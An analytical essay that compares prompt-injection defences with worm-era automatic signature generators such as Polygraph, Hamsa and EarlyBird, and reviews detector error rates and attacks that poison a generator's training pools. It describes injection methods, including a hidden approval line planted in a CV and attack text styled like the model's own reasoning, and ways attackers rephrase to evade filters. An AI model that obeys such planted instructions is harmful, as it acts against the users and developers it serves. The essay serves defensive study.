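# Can automatic signature generation keep pace with prompt injection attacks?

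## Prompt injection, detection signatures and what keeping pace would mean

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker plants instructions in material the model will process, and the model follows them as though they came from its user or developer. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that read outside material and act through tools such as email, browsers or code. An agent under attack may send a message or move a file, not just give a bad answer as a chatbot might.

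One possible protection comes from network security. In the early 2000s, researchers built programs called automatic signature generators, which analyzed attacks on computer networks and automatically wrote rules to block further copies. Attackers can change an attack once a rule blocks it, so a generator is useful only if it produces rules soon enough and they still work on the altered attack.

### How instructions get in with the data

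*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may look up stored documents and reason about a plan. It then issues a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The result goes into the agent's context, the text from which the model produces its next step, and the loop repeats. The developer and the user are trusted, but a stranger may have written the file. All of this text sits in the same context, with only textual separators between the parts.

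Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden a line in a CV that tells any system reading it to approve the candidate for interview. When the agent opens the CV, the line enters the model's context with everything else, and the model may obey it. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token (a unit of text) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never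 be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

Developers try to impose a boundary by wrapping each piece of text in tags that name its source and training models to give user text more authority than tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags work. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which tag surrounded a passage. They then applied it to a conversation in which every line carried the user's tag, including lines written in the style of the model's own reasoning. Style outweighed the tag in those lines, which the classifier gave, on average, an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being user text. The same measure also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make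 agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Models separate instructions from data to varying degrees, and researchers can score how well they do it. *ASIDE* (2025) follows a procedure that uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and data, with an unrelated instruction inserted into one part or the other. A model scores well if it carries out the inserted instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data.

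### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Injection is direct when the attacker types the malicious text into the application, and indirect when the text arrives in a web page, an email or a tool's output. The CV is a case of indirect injection, and the recruiter may never see the hidden line. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection in terms of this situation, where a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model.

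A jailbreak instead targets the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Willison (2024), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to people using the two words interchangeably. His definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, says prompt injection requires an application to join trusted and untrusted text. If the recruiter coaxed the model into writing something its developer had trained it to refuse, that would be a jailbreak. The candidate's hidden line would not trigger a safety filter, since approving a CV is an ordinary task for the agent.

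Sources differ on whether "prompt injection" includes jailbreaking. OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of security risks, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection, as Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out. The distinction matters for training detectors. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) notes that some detectors conflate the two attacks, which may add to their false alarms. People chatting directly with a model rarely use prompt injection against themselves, so a detector that screens all of a provider's traffic must avoid flagging an enormous volume of conversation.

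### The signature generator's cycle

A network worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a host file or any action by a user. IEEE's *Worm* contrasts it with a virus, which has to attach itself to a carrier. The worm enters the next machine by sending a request that exploits a flaw in the software running there. A signature is a test that takes little computation and marks such a request as malicious. It may be a set of byte strings, with a filter that blocks any request containing all of them.

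Security experts originally wrote signatures by hand, typically hours or days after a worm appeared, according to *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song's paper on an automatic signature generator. Singh, Estan and colleagues argued in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (2004) that modern worms spread too fast for any response involving a human to contain an outbreak.

An automatic generator begins by collecting samples. A monitor at the edge of a network records incoming traffic; for agents, the equivalent would be a store of the emails, pages and CVs they have opened. A labeller then sorts the samples into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. Some worm labellers relied on rough signs, such as traffic reaching a decoy computer that no legitimate user had reason to contact. Others monitored a running server and traced each break-in to the request that caused it, which was far more accurate.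 Newsome and colleagues considered the available labellers either too inaccurate or too slow to block individual attacks. Signatures are therefore used to apply the labeller's findings from a few samples to every input, with little computation.

The rule learner then turns the two pools into a signature. In the simplest case, it looks for strings that recur throughout the suspicious pool and seldom occur in the innocuous one. If ten suspicious CVs share a phrase that ordinary CVs never contain, the phrase is a candidate. The learner can't check whether samples are in the right pool, and misplaced samples in either pool can spoil the signature. Newsome and colleagues assumed that the suspicious pool would contain some harmless samples, which they called noise, and that the innocuous pool would contain some attacks.

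The operator then deploys the signature in a filter and, ideally, reports the filter's errors back to the generator, which revises the rule. Newsome and colleagues expected this feedback to help a generator follow attacks that change over time. OpenAI already runs a related cycle. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how the company trains language models to discover new injections and uses the successful ones to strengthen its monitoring. It also retrains the agent on them, whereas the worm systems left the vulnerable software unchanged.

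### Error rates when attacks are rare

A false negative is an attack that the rule lets through, and a false positive is a harmless input that it blocks. Both matter, but when attacks are rare, most of the blocked inputs an operator sees are false positives.

Take 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 contain attacks, and a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It flags 90 attacks. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 documents, which is 9,999. Of some 10,000 flagged documents, fewer than one in a hundred is an attack. In general, if *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks caught and *f* the false positive rate, then

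share of flags that are real attacks = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Perfect detection would hardly help here, since it would catch only ten more attacks among ten thousand false alarms. Only a lower false positive rate would substantially raise the share of alerts that are real attacks, as the table shows for the same documents and the same 90% detection rate.

| False positive rate | Harmless documents flagged | Share of flags that are real attacks |
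|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90% |

Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small computer site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit what a detector can achieve, and he expected staff to start ignoring a system that raised too many of them.

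Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. At that rate, the detector above would raise about 1,400 false alarms for every injection it caught. The true rate of attacks may be higher, because the search relied on a list of known phrases and missed anything worded differently, or lower, because many of the pages it found belong to site owners trying to keep AI systems off their content. An agent that handles a targeted person's email could also meet attacks far more often than one browsing at random.

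With automatic blocking, nobody has to read ten thousand false alarms, but ten thousand harmless documents never reach the agent. False positives affect a larger share of tasks than of documents, because one task may involve many documents. With a 1% false positive rate and fifty documents per task, about 40% of tasks would hit at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect on two benchmarks of simulated agent work. One popular detector flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs on the first benchmark, enough to stop 69% of the tasks. Another detector classified a message confirming a changed password as an attack, with full confidence.

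Across the fifteen detectors that Liu tested, false positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. The best detector flagged almost no harmless outputs and, with its threshold set to allow 1% false positives, caught 82% of the attacks on one benchmark and all of them on the other. This is a strong result, but the first benchmark had only 339 harmless outputs, and even zero false alarms in 339 is statistically compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 0.9%. A test this small cannot establish whether a detector belongs in the first row of the table or the last. When Jacob and colleagues set a stricter false positive limit of 0.1%, their own detector caught 65% of attacks and a prominent earlier one caught 9%.

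A good overall score can hide a detector's tendency to block harmless text. Detector papers often report F1, a single number that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data still blocked about a third of a set of harmless texts on security-related subjects. They chose difficult texts, so this figure does not estimate everyday performance. But a company's security staff, who often write about attacks, could find such a detector unusable.

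### Three measures of pace

"Keeping pace" is vague, but it splits into three quantities that researchers can measure.

*Delay* is the time between an attack's first appearance and the deployment of a rule against it. The second quantity is the number of attacks the generator must see before it can write a usable rule. *Automatic Attack Signature Generation* (2013) summarises a review in which Rashid Waraich compared twelve worm-era generators, partly on this number. Worms provided many samples because each infected machine sent out more copies, but an injection written for one company's mailbox may appear only once. *Coverage*, the third quantity, is the share of the attack's next variation that the rule still catches.

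Improving one of these three numbers can worsen another. A generator that waits for more samples takes longer, and one that uses few samples may base its signature on a coincidence. Kim and Karp (2004) found a fundamental trade-off in *Autograph*, another worm-era system, between producing a signature early and making it specific enough to match the worm and little else. All three numbers are meaningful only at a stated false positive rate, because a rule that blocked every document would need no samples, take no time to produce and cover every future attack.

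Coverage probably matters most against an attacker who keeps changing the attack text. If each variation is used for a day and a rule takes six hours to produce, the rule protects for the remaining eighteen. If the attacker changes the text every hour, the rule always arrives after the variation it was written for has been replaced, and it helps only to the extent that it catches variations nobody has seen yet.

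*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the hand-written text patterns of an open-source detector on 8,276 attacks that were not used to design it. The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect attacks without such wording. On the open web, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. This repetition looks encouraging for signatures, but a search by known phrases will find attacks that resemble one another, and attackers who face no filter have little reason to vary their text.

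### What software forces and language may not

Worm research is a useful comparison because worms pose a similar problem to prompt injection. In both cases, an attacker can automate and vary the attack, a defender has a slow labeller and wants a fast rule, and harmless traffic vastly outnumbers malicious traffic. Worm researchers also had years to build signature generators, attack them and work out mathematically what they can learn.

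Their optimism rested on the limits to how much a worm can change and still work. A polymorphic worm changes its form with each copy while keeping its effect, and it can scramble most of its content freely. But the vulnerable program checks for particular values as it processes a request, and a request without them never reaches the faulty code. Newsome and colleagues surveyed over fifteen known flaws and found that nearly all of them forced any working exploit to contain certain fixed bytes, which they called invariant. Where invariant bytes exist, a signature can match them, and the attacker cannot remove them without breaking the attack.

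Natural language may constrain attackers much less. The hidden line in the CV could be an order, a polite request, a forged note from the hiring manager or a sentence in another language, and a model might act on any of these. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares spotting a well-developed injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

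Still, an injection has to influence the model, and that may limit how it can be written. When Ye and colleagues rewrote attack texts to keep their argument but remove the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Style was nearly a requirement for that one kind of attack. But a style is much less specific than a fixed string of bytes, and ordinary documents can share it, so a rule that matched it could again produce false positives.

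## Experiments on generating worm signatures

A worm sends copies of the same program to every machine it attacks, so its traffic should contain a long run of bytes that ordinary traffic lacks. Three signature generators from 2003 and 2004 searched for that run. They worked well on the worms circulating at the time, but a polymorphic worm may not contain such a run, so researchers built more elaborate generators over the next two years.

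### One long string

The earliest of the three experiments, Kreibich and Crowcroft's *Honeycomb*, took its samples from a decoy computer, known as a honeypot, and treated everything the honeypot received as suspicious. The program compared each new connection with earlier ones to the same service and found the longest string of bytes that each pair shared. If a string exceeded a minimum length, the program stored it as a signature.

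In a 24-hour test on an unfiltered home internet connection, Honeycomb produced 25 signatures containing byte strings, with an average length of 136 bytes. It generated its signatures for the Slammer and Code Red II worms from six and three copies, respectively. Kreibich and Crowcroft called these two signatures extremely precise, but they reported no false positive rate for any of the 25. They also warned that long strings built into some ordinary protocols could cause Honeycomb to generate signatures for harmless traffic.

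Singh and colleagues used a system called EarlyBird to monitor all the traffic on a network, so they didn't have to wait for a worm to reach a honeypot. They reasoned that the same string rarely travels from many senders to many recipients unless a worm is spreading. EarlyBird examined 40-byte strings in each packet, the unit in which networks carry data, and counted how often each string occurred. If a string recurred more than three times within a minute, EarlyBird began counting its distinct senders and recipients. Once both counts passed 30, the string became a signature.

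This method depended on the worm having a lot of unchanging content. To keep up with the traffic, EarlyBird tracked only one in 64 of the possible strings. Every worm then active had at least 400 unchanging bytes, so the chance of missing all of a worm's strings was at most 0.36%. EarlyBird could easily have missed a worm with only a few dozen unchanging bytes.

EarlyBird ran for eight months at the University of California, San Diego, on a link serving roughly 5,000 computers. It detected every worm outbreak reported on public security mailing lists during that time, sometimes hours or days before anyone had published a signature. One worm, Kibvu.B, made only 37 infection attempts in the 40 minutes after it first appeared, but they went to 30 different destinations, just enough to trigger the alarm.

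The threshold of 30 was a compromise between delay and false positives. With a threshold of two senders and two recipients, EarlyBird detected Slammer within one second, and with a threshold of 30 it took up to five seconds. But the lower threshold produced about a hundred times as many signatures, most of them probably false. The extra four seconds mattered little, since simulations cited by Singh and colleagues suggest that defenders have perhaps 60 seconds to contain a worm as fast as Slammer.

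Even at the higher threshold, some harmless strings met the criteria for a worm, including more than 2,000 variants of standard email and web headers, bulk advertising email, and popular files on BitTorrent. The researchers put the recurring cases on a whitelist of strings that should never become signatures. Documents that agents read would need similar exceptions, because legal disclaimers and newsletter footers also reach many people from many senders. Counting recipients could help only against mass campaigns, not one-off injections.

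Kim and Karp's Autograph used a different labeller, which flagged any sender that had tried to contact addresses where no computer answered, as worms do when they search for victims at random. The labeller put all later traffic from that sender into the suspicious pool. Autograph then cut each sample in the pool into blocks and made the most common block a signature. It set aside the samples that the signature matched and repeated the process until its signatures covered a chosen share of the pool.

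Autograph cut the data into blocks, ending a block wherever a particular pattern occurred, so that an inserted byte usually changed only the block around it. If every block had the same length, a worm could insert one byte near the start and shift the content of every block after it.

In one day of web traffic from a research institute, about 5% of the traffic Autograph flagged as suspicious was harmless. When Kim and Karp set it to cover between 90% and 94.8% of the flagged traffic, it caught every worm request and blocked nothing else. Above 94.8%, it also generated signatures for the harmless traffic. They tested the signatures on the same day's traffic used to generate them, and they expected the error-free range to differ elsewhere. An operator would need to know roughly how much of the flagged traffic was harmless to choose a good setting.

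A simulation also tested how quickly Autograph could respond to a new worm spreading among about 339,000 vulnerable machines. A typical monitor working alone needed over 9,000 seconds to collect five samples, by which time the worm had infected more than a quarter of the machines. With 63 monitors at different sites, the first to collect five samples did so in just under 4,000 seconds, when the worm had infected fewer than 1% of the machines. Sharing the addresses of suspicious senders cut this to about 1,500 seconds. All of this delay came from waiting for samples, so cooperation between sites reduced it far more than a faster rule learner could have.

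### Why a changing worm defeats a single string

Kreibich and Crowcroft noted in a footnote that their good results held only for non-polymorphic worms. Kim and Karp built a polymorphic version of Code Red II. They randomized its filler and program code but kept the opening command of the request and a 56-byte sequence that triggered the flaw. Autograph could still find a common string if it used short blocks, but Kim and Karp cautioned that signatures this short might also match harmless traffic.

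Newsome and colleagues showed how little a polymorphic worm might leave for such a system to find. They divided the bytes of a worm into three classes:

- *Invariant bytes* are the fixed values that every working copy must contain.
- *Wildcard bytes* can take any value without affecting the worm.
- *Code bytes* make up the worm's program. A polymorphic worm typically encrypts most of this program with a new key for each copy and disguises the short decryption routine differently each time.

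Invariant bytes have two main sources. One is the format of the request, which must include the keywords or values that lead the server to the faulty code. The other is the value that most of these exploits put in a memory location to control which instruction the server runs next. That value has to lead to the attacker's code, and few values do so reliably. For the original Code Red worm, a public database listed only six that would work across two versions of Windows 2000.

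One of Newsome and colleagues' examples was an exploit for the Apache web server. The only content that stayed the same in every copy was the keywords "GET" and "HTTP/1.1", the keyword "Host:" twice, and part of a memory address. The keywords also appear in ordinary web requests. The part of the address is only two to four bytes long, short enough to occur by chance in an uploaded file, and when they searched real web traffic, they found those bytes in harmless requests. So no single string appeared in every copy of the worm and nowhere else.

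One of the six exploits that the researchers described in detail required even less fixed content, with no invariant keywords and only the address. However, the tools that attackers actually used to disguise code were far from perfect. The researchers generated 100 outputs from one such tool, Clet, and found several strings that occurred in all of them. They chose not to rely on these strings because the tool's developers could probably remove many of them.

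### From tokens to signatures

Newsome and colleagues' generator, Polygraph, combines several short strings that would each be too common to use alone. It first extracts tokens, which are strings of at least two bytes that occur in at least a set number of suspicious samples. It ignores a fragment of a longer token, such as "TTP" in "HTTP", unless the fragment also occurs often enough outside that token. It then discards everything in the samples that is not a token.

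Polygraph can assemble the tokens into three types of signature. A *conjunction signature* matches any request that contains all of its tokens, in any order. To generate one from clean samples, the system takes every token the samples share.

A *token-subsequence signature* also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed order, which makes it more specific than a conjunction of the same tokens. But if the worm can rearrange some of its invariant content, the signature will include only the tokens that keep a consistent order, and it may then match more harmless traffic than the conjunction would.

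To find ordered tokens, Polygraph lines up two samples so that matching characters coincide, then lines up the result with the next sample, and so on. Choosing the alignment that matches the most characters can produce a poor signature. Newsome and colleagues gave the example of the strings "oxnxexzxtwox" and "ytwoyoynyeyz". The longest sequence of characters that occurs in both in the same order is o, n, e, z, with other characters in between. Aligning the strings on those four characters misses the unbroken word "two", which they also share but which is one character shorter.

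The word is a much better signature. In a random string of 1,000 bytes, the letters o, n, e and z appear somewhere in that order 54.8% of the time. The word "two" can start at 998 positions, and at each one the chance that all three bytes are right is 1 in 256³, or about 1 in 17 million. The total probability is about 0.0000595, or 0.006%. (The paper prints the figure as 0.0000595%, apparently without having converted the probability to a percentage.)

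Polygraph therefore penalizes gaps. It scores an alignment as

score = number of matching characters − 0.8 × number of gaps,

without counting the text before the first match or after the last. The four scattered letters have three gaps between them and score 4 − 2.4 = 1.6. The word has no gaps and scores 3, so Polygraph prefers it.

The third type, the *Bayes signature*, gives each token a weight and does not require every token to be present. If a token occurs in a share *t* of the suspicious samples and a share *s* of harmless traffic, its weight is based on log(*t*/*s*). A token that is equally common in both gets zero weight, and one that is common in attacks but rare elsewhere gets a large weight. Polygraph adds up the weights of the tokens in a request and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it tests the signature on its own samples and picks the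 value that catches the most suspicious ones without exceeding a chosen false positive rate on the innocuous pool.

Adding the weights this way assumes that tokens occur independently, which is only approximately true. But if some copies of the worm lack one of the tokens, a Bayes signature may still catch them, whereas a conjunction or ordered signature misses them.

### Separating mixed samples

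The suspicious pool may contain samples from several worms, as well as noise. A conjunction of the tokens shared by the whole pool would contain only the most ordinary ones, so it would block a lot of harmless traffic.

For its two exact signature types, Polygraph deals with this by clustering. It starts with each sample as its own cluster. For every pair of clusters, it computes the signature the two would share and measures how often that signature matches the innocuous pool. It merges the pair whose signature has the lowest false positive rate, since samples that share a rare combination of tokens probably come from the same worm. It keeps merging until any further merge would produce too many false positives, then outputs a signature for each cluster with at least three samples.

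The procedure never undoes a merge, so if two samples from different worms happen to resemble each other, merging them early can spoil the final signatures. The number of signatures it has to compute also grows with the square of the number of samples. On the researchers' computers, clustering 25 samples took up to ten minutes, while generating one signature from 100 clean samples took less than ten seconds.

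### Polygraph's error rates

No polymorphic worm had yet appeared on the internet, so Newsome and colleagues made their own from three real exploits. Two attacked web servers, and one attacked a DNS server, which translates domain names into network addresses. They filled all the wildcard and code bytes with random values to simulate perfectly disguised worms.

The researchers used recordings from real networks as harmless traffic. Polygraph learned from 45,111 web connections recorded over five days at a research laboratory. The researchers then measured false positives on 125,301 connections from a later ten-day period. For DNS, they used 500,000 connections for learning and 1,000,000 for testing, all from the same day. They ran each experiment five times and reported the second-worst result.

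The next table shows how much harmless traffic each type of signature matched for the Apache worm and the DNS worm. The two single-string rows are for comparison. The "best" string is the one that caused the fewest false positives of all the strings tried.

| Signature | False positives, Apache worm | False positives, DNS worm |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% | 0.3279% |
| Best single string | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
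| Conjunction | 0.0024% | 0% |
| Ordered tokens | 0.0008% | 0% |
| Bayes | 0.008% | 0.0023% |

None of these signatures missed a copy of the worm. The longest string shared by copies of the Apache worm was the standard "HTTP/1.1" marker, and a filter that used it would have blocked nearly all web traffic. Signatures that combined tokens avoided this problem. The ordered signature had a false positive rate of 0.0008%, more than a hundred times lower than the strict 0.1% limit at which Jacob and colleagues tested prompt injection detectors.

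The differences among the better signatures are less certain than they appear in the table. Out of 125,301 connections, 0.0008% is one connection, 0.0024% is three and 0.008% is ten. Ordered tokens therefore did better than a conjunction by only two connections, at one laboratory.

The Bayes signatures did no better than the best single string because one token dominated each of them. For the Apache worm, the address fragment had a weight of 3.15 and the other five tokens together contributed about 0.12. The threshold was 1.99, so any request containing the fragment was flagged. For the DNS worm, a slightly higher threshold would have required both tokens to be present and eliminated the false positives.

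In every trial, three samples of a worm were enough for Polygraph to generate a working signature. Two were never enough, because any two samples share some tokens by coincidence, and a signature that required those tokens missed all other copies of the worm.

The next experiment gave Polygraph five worm samples mixed with up to 50 harmless requests as noise. Even when harmless requests made up 91% of the pool, clustering isolated the five worm samples and produced the same signatures as without noise. The Bayes method, which did not use clustering, worked until noise exceeded 80% of the pool and then missed every attack, because Polygraph was set to build Bayes signatures only from tokens that occurred in at least 20% of the pool.

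Noise did more damage through false positives. When the pool contained many harmless requests, some were similar enough to form clusters, and Polygraph generated signatures for those too. At the highest noise level in the Apache experiment, these extra signatures blocked about 1% of harmless web traffic under the two exact methods, and the Bayes signature blocked about 10%. Newsome and colleagues suspected that a larger and more varied innocuous pool would have revealed the bad signatures before Polygraph issued them. In another test, with two web worms in the same pool, the exact methods generated a separate signature for each worm, and the Bayes method generated one that covered both.

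### A faster learner that expects noise

The slow part of Polygraph was clustering, which it needed because of noise. A learner can simply collect the tokens that all the samples share if there is no noise, but otherwise it has to find a signature for the worm samples without knowing which ones they are, and the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the size of the pool. *Hamsa* (Li, Sanghi and colleagues, 2006) proved that finding the best signature in this situation is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

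Their generator, Hamsa, builds an approximate answer one token at a time. It first chooses the token that covers the most suspicious samples, considering only tokens that occur in at most 15% of normal traffic. It then looks for a second token that keeps as many of those samples as possible, with the two tokens occurring together in at most 7.5% of normal traffic. The limit halves each round, to about 0.001% by the fifteenth. Finally, Hamsa compares the token sets from all rounds and selects the one that best balances suspicious samples covered against harmless traffic matched.

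This works because every worm sample contains an invariant token. If that token is rare enough to qualify, any other token that Hamsa chooses over it must have at least as much coverage. The signatures resemble Polygraph's conjunctions, except that they can require a token to occur several times, as with the two "Host:" keywords in the Apache exploit. Li and colleagues also proved a worst-case bound on the share of attacks that these signatures can miss, under certain assumptions about the worm.

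Dropping the clustering made Hamsa much faster. In direct comparisons, it ran 64 to 361 times faster than Polygraph. It processed 500 suspicious samples, 20% of them noise, against 100 MB of normal traffic within 6 seconds if the traffic was already in memory, and in about 15 seconds if it had to be read from disk. Autograph's cooperating monitors spent 1,500 seconds collecting samples in simulation, so computing the rule this quickly adds almost nothing to the delay.

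Li and colleagues tested Hamsa on five artificial worms. Three were polymorphic versions of real web exploits, and the other two came from publicly available disguising tools, Clet and the newer TAPiON. Hamsa's signatures caught all 5,000 fresh samples of each worm. The signatures for the three exploits caused no false positives on 16 GB of normal web traffic.

The signatures for the two tools did worse, matching 0.06% of normal traffic for Clet and 0.18% for TAPiON. The Clet signature consisted of three fragments of two or three bytes each. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, as in the earlier example, only about 5% of the inputs flagged by a rule with the TAPiON signature's false positive rate would be attacks.

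These two worms also required more samples. Ten were enough for the three exploits, even with 20% noise, but pools of 10 to 50 sometimes produced signatures that were too narrow for these two. Clet can pad a worm with English words to make it resemble normal traffic, and 95% of its outputs contained the letters "ER". In a small pool, every sample might contain "ER", and Hamsa's signature would then require it and miss the other 5% of attacks. Li and colleagues recommended about 100 samples for an unknown worm.

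Polygraph could learn from three samples partly because its test worms used random filler, in which long strings rarely match by chance. Chance matches are much more common in English text, including prompt injections. Ten injected emails may all contain "please", "the following" and "your account" even if none of these phrases is necessary to the attack, and a learner needs enough samples to rule out the unnecessary ones.

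### Rules for a text-based attack

SQL injection is somewhere between worms and prompt injection, because it is text but a database parses it by strict grammatical rules. *pSigene* (Modelo-Howard, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2014) generates signatures for SQL injection, starting from public collections of attacks rather than live traffic.

A poster by Gutierrez, Avery and colleagues outlines the four steps. The system first gathers about 30,000 attack samples by crawling security websites. It then describes each sample by about 160 features, drawn from the attacks themselves and from existing detection rules. Next it groups samples with similar features and identifies the features that distinguish each group. Finally, it fits a logistic regression to each group, a statistical model that weights the features to estimate the probability that a new request belongs with the attacks. This produced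 nine signatures, each meant to cover variations on its group's attacks as well as exact copies.

Gutierrez and colleagues tested them on 7,200 malicious and 1.4 million harmless web requests, beside the rules of three widely used security tools:

| Rules | Attacks detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Bro | 73.23% | 0% |
| Snort (Emerging Threats) | 79.55% | 0.1742% |
| ModSecurity | 96.07% | 0.0515% |
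| pSigene, nine signatures | 86.53% | 0.037% |
| pSigene, seven signatures | 82.72% | 0.016% |

The nine signatures missed about 970 attacks and blocked roughly 520 harmless requests. Snort's rules missed more attacks and blocked more harmless requests. ModSecurity caught considerably more attacks than the nine signatures but produced some additional false positives, so automatic generation was competitive in this test but did not replace the best existing rules. Leaving out two of the nine signatures cut their false positives by more than half and lowered the detection rate by about four percentage points.

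The result shows that a generator can learn useful rules for an attack made of text, and that those rules can match more than exact copies. But the text in SQL injection has to work as part of a database command, so the attacker must use the keywords and punctuation of a formal language, much as a worm must follow the format of a request. A prompt injection only has to get a model to follow it, so its wording is less constrained.

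The poster also describes early work on phishing, which is closer to prompt injection than worms are because it uses ordinary language to influence its reader. From about 70,000 phishing messages, the system formed groups with characteristic words. One group included "apologize", "inconvenience", "click" and "security", and another included "reply", "please" and "money". Genuine messages from banks and shops use these words too. The poster gives no detection or false positive rates for phishing, so it doesn't show whether such groups would make usable signatures.

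### Samples that nobody had designed to mislead

In all of these experiments, the attackers worked mainly on disguising the attack and did little to manipulate the learner. The worms in Polygraph's main tests had random filler, and the noise came from ordinary traffic. The attacks on security websites were posted for people to study, and the people who wrote them presumably had no interest in distorting a future signature generator. The low error rates therefore measure how well the systems learn from samples that weren't designed to mislead them.

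Li and colleagues assumed that an attacker cannot control which worm samples reach the generator, and wrote that no system could produce good signatures otherwise. They suggested collecting samples from many parts of the internet, so that the whole pool would be hard for one attacker to control. They also assumed that misclassified harmless requests would look like normal traffic, but acknowledged new research in which an attacker deliberately sent misleading noise.

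Worm researchers could partly defend the first assumption, because a spreading worm sends copies to thousands of places and its author cannot easily choose which copies a defender records. The assumption is harder to defend for prompt injection, because an attacker who targets a particular company's agent may write every malicious email that the company's signature generator receives, and can decide what those emails have in common.

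## Experiments in which the attacker misleads the rule learner

In 2006 and 2007, several research groups tested signature generators against attackers who knew how the generators worked. Such an attacker may want the generator to write rules that miss the worm, or rules that block legitimate traffic. The attacker can cause either because he writes much of the material the generator learns from. Most machine learning methods assume that examples come from an indifferent source, such as nature, or from a helpful teacher. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song, who had also built Polygraph, described the author of a worm as a malicious teacher.

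### Noise sent on purpose

Polygraph had tolerated suspicious pools in which 80% of the samples were accidental noise. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues measured how much noise it could tolerate when the attacker designed the noise.

Their simulated worm sent decoys along with its attacks. Each decoy was a request that resembled the copy of the worm it accompanied but exploited nothing. Most labellers of the time judged traffic by its sender, destination or general appearance, so they would have put both the attacks and the decoys in the suspicious pool.

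Polygraph's clustering merges the samples that share the rarest content. Each decoy shared more distinctive content with its own copy of the worm than two copies of the worm shared with each other, so Polygraph tended to pair worms with decoys. The resulting signatures left out the invariant bytes.

The decoys misled the Bayes method differently, by including text found in a minority of ordinary requests. Polygraph gave that text a large weight, so some harmless requests scored higher than the worm, and no threshold could separate the two. In one test with equal numbers of decoys and worm samples, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also flagged 11.74% of the requests in the innocuous pool. With any higher threshold, the signature missed every copy of the worm.

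Perdisci and colleagues ran the full attack 45 times with one choice of decoy text and 20 times with another, at two noise levels. They counted an exact signature as spoiled if it did not match the worm, and a Bayes signature as spoiled if it could catch the worm only by blocking more than 1% of harmless requests. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Signature type | First text, 50% noise | First text, 67% noise | Second text, 50% noise | Second text, 67% noise |
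|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Ordered tokens | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

At 50% noise, all three signature types failed in the same run less than half the time. In the other runs, Polygraph produced at least one useful signature, though an operator would have had to pick it out from the bad ones. At 67% noise, Polygraph usually produced nothing useful. These numbers are rough because each pool contained only five worm samples and Perdisci and colleagues had to write their own version of Polygraph from its published description.

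They considered filtering out requests that contained the misleading text, but doubted this would work. The attacker can choose from a wide range of text and change it over time, and a filter broad enough to cover all of it might also remove content that a good signature needs. They concluded that such generators remain vulnerable unless the labeller can keep decoys out of the suspicious pool.

### Keeping decoys out of the pool

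A labeller that monitors the running server, such as TaintCheck, can keep decoys out of the suspicious pool because they don't exploit anything. But Newsome and colleagues noted that this monitoring slows the server significantly. Perdisci and colleagues left such labellers out of their study because they considered them largely limited to attacks on applications, while many worms attacked the operating system.

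*SAS*, by Kong, Jhi and colleagues, describes a system meant to filter the pool without running the vulnerable server. The system translates the bytes of each suspicious request into machine instructions and discards those that could have no useful effect in a working program. For example, an instruction that uses a value that no earlier instruction has set is probably not part of real code. Decoys and ordinary requests usually contain no working program, so little or nothing of them remains.

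SAS then builds its signature from the remaining instructions. It looks for four activities typical of a worm that decrypts itself: finding its own position in memory, repeating a step, jumping to another part of the program, and decrypting. The signature is a statistical model of the order in which these activities occur and the bytes that usually accompany each one, so it depends less on any particular string than a Polygraph or Hamsa signature does.

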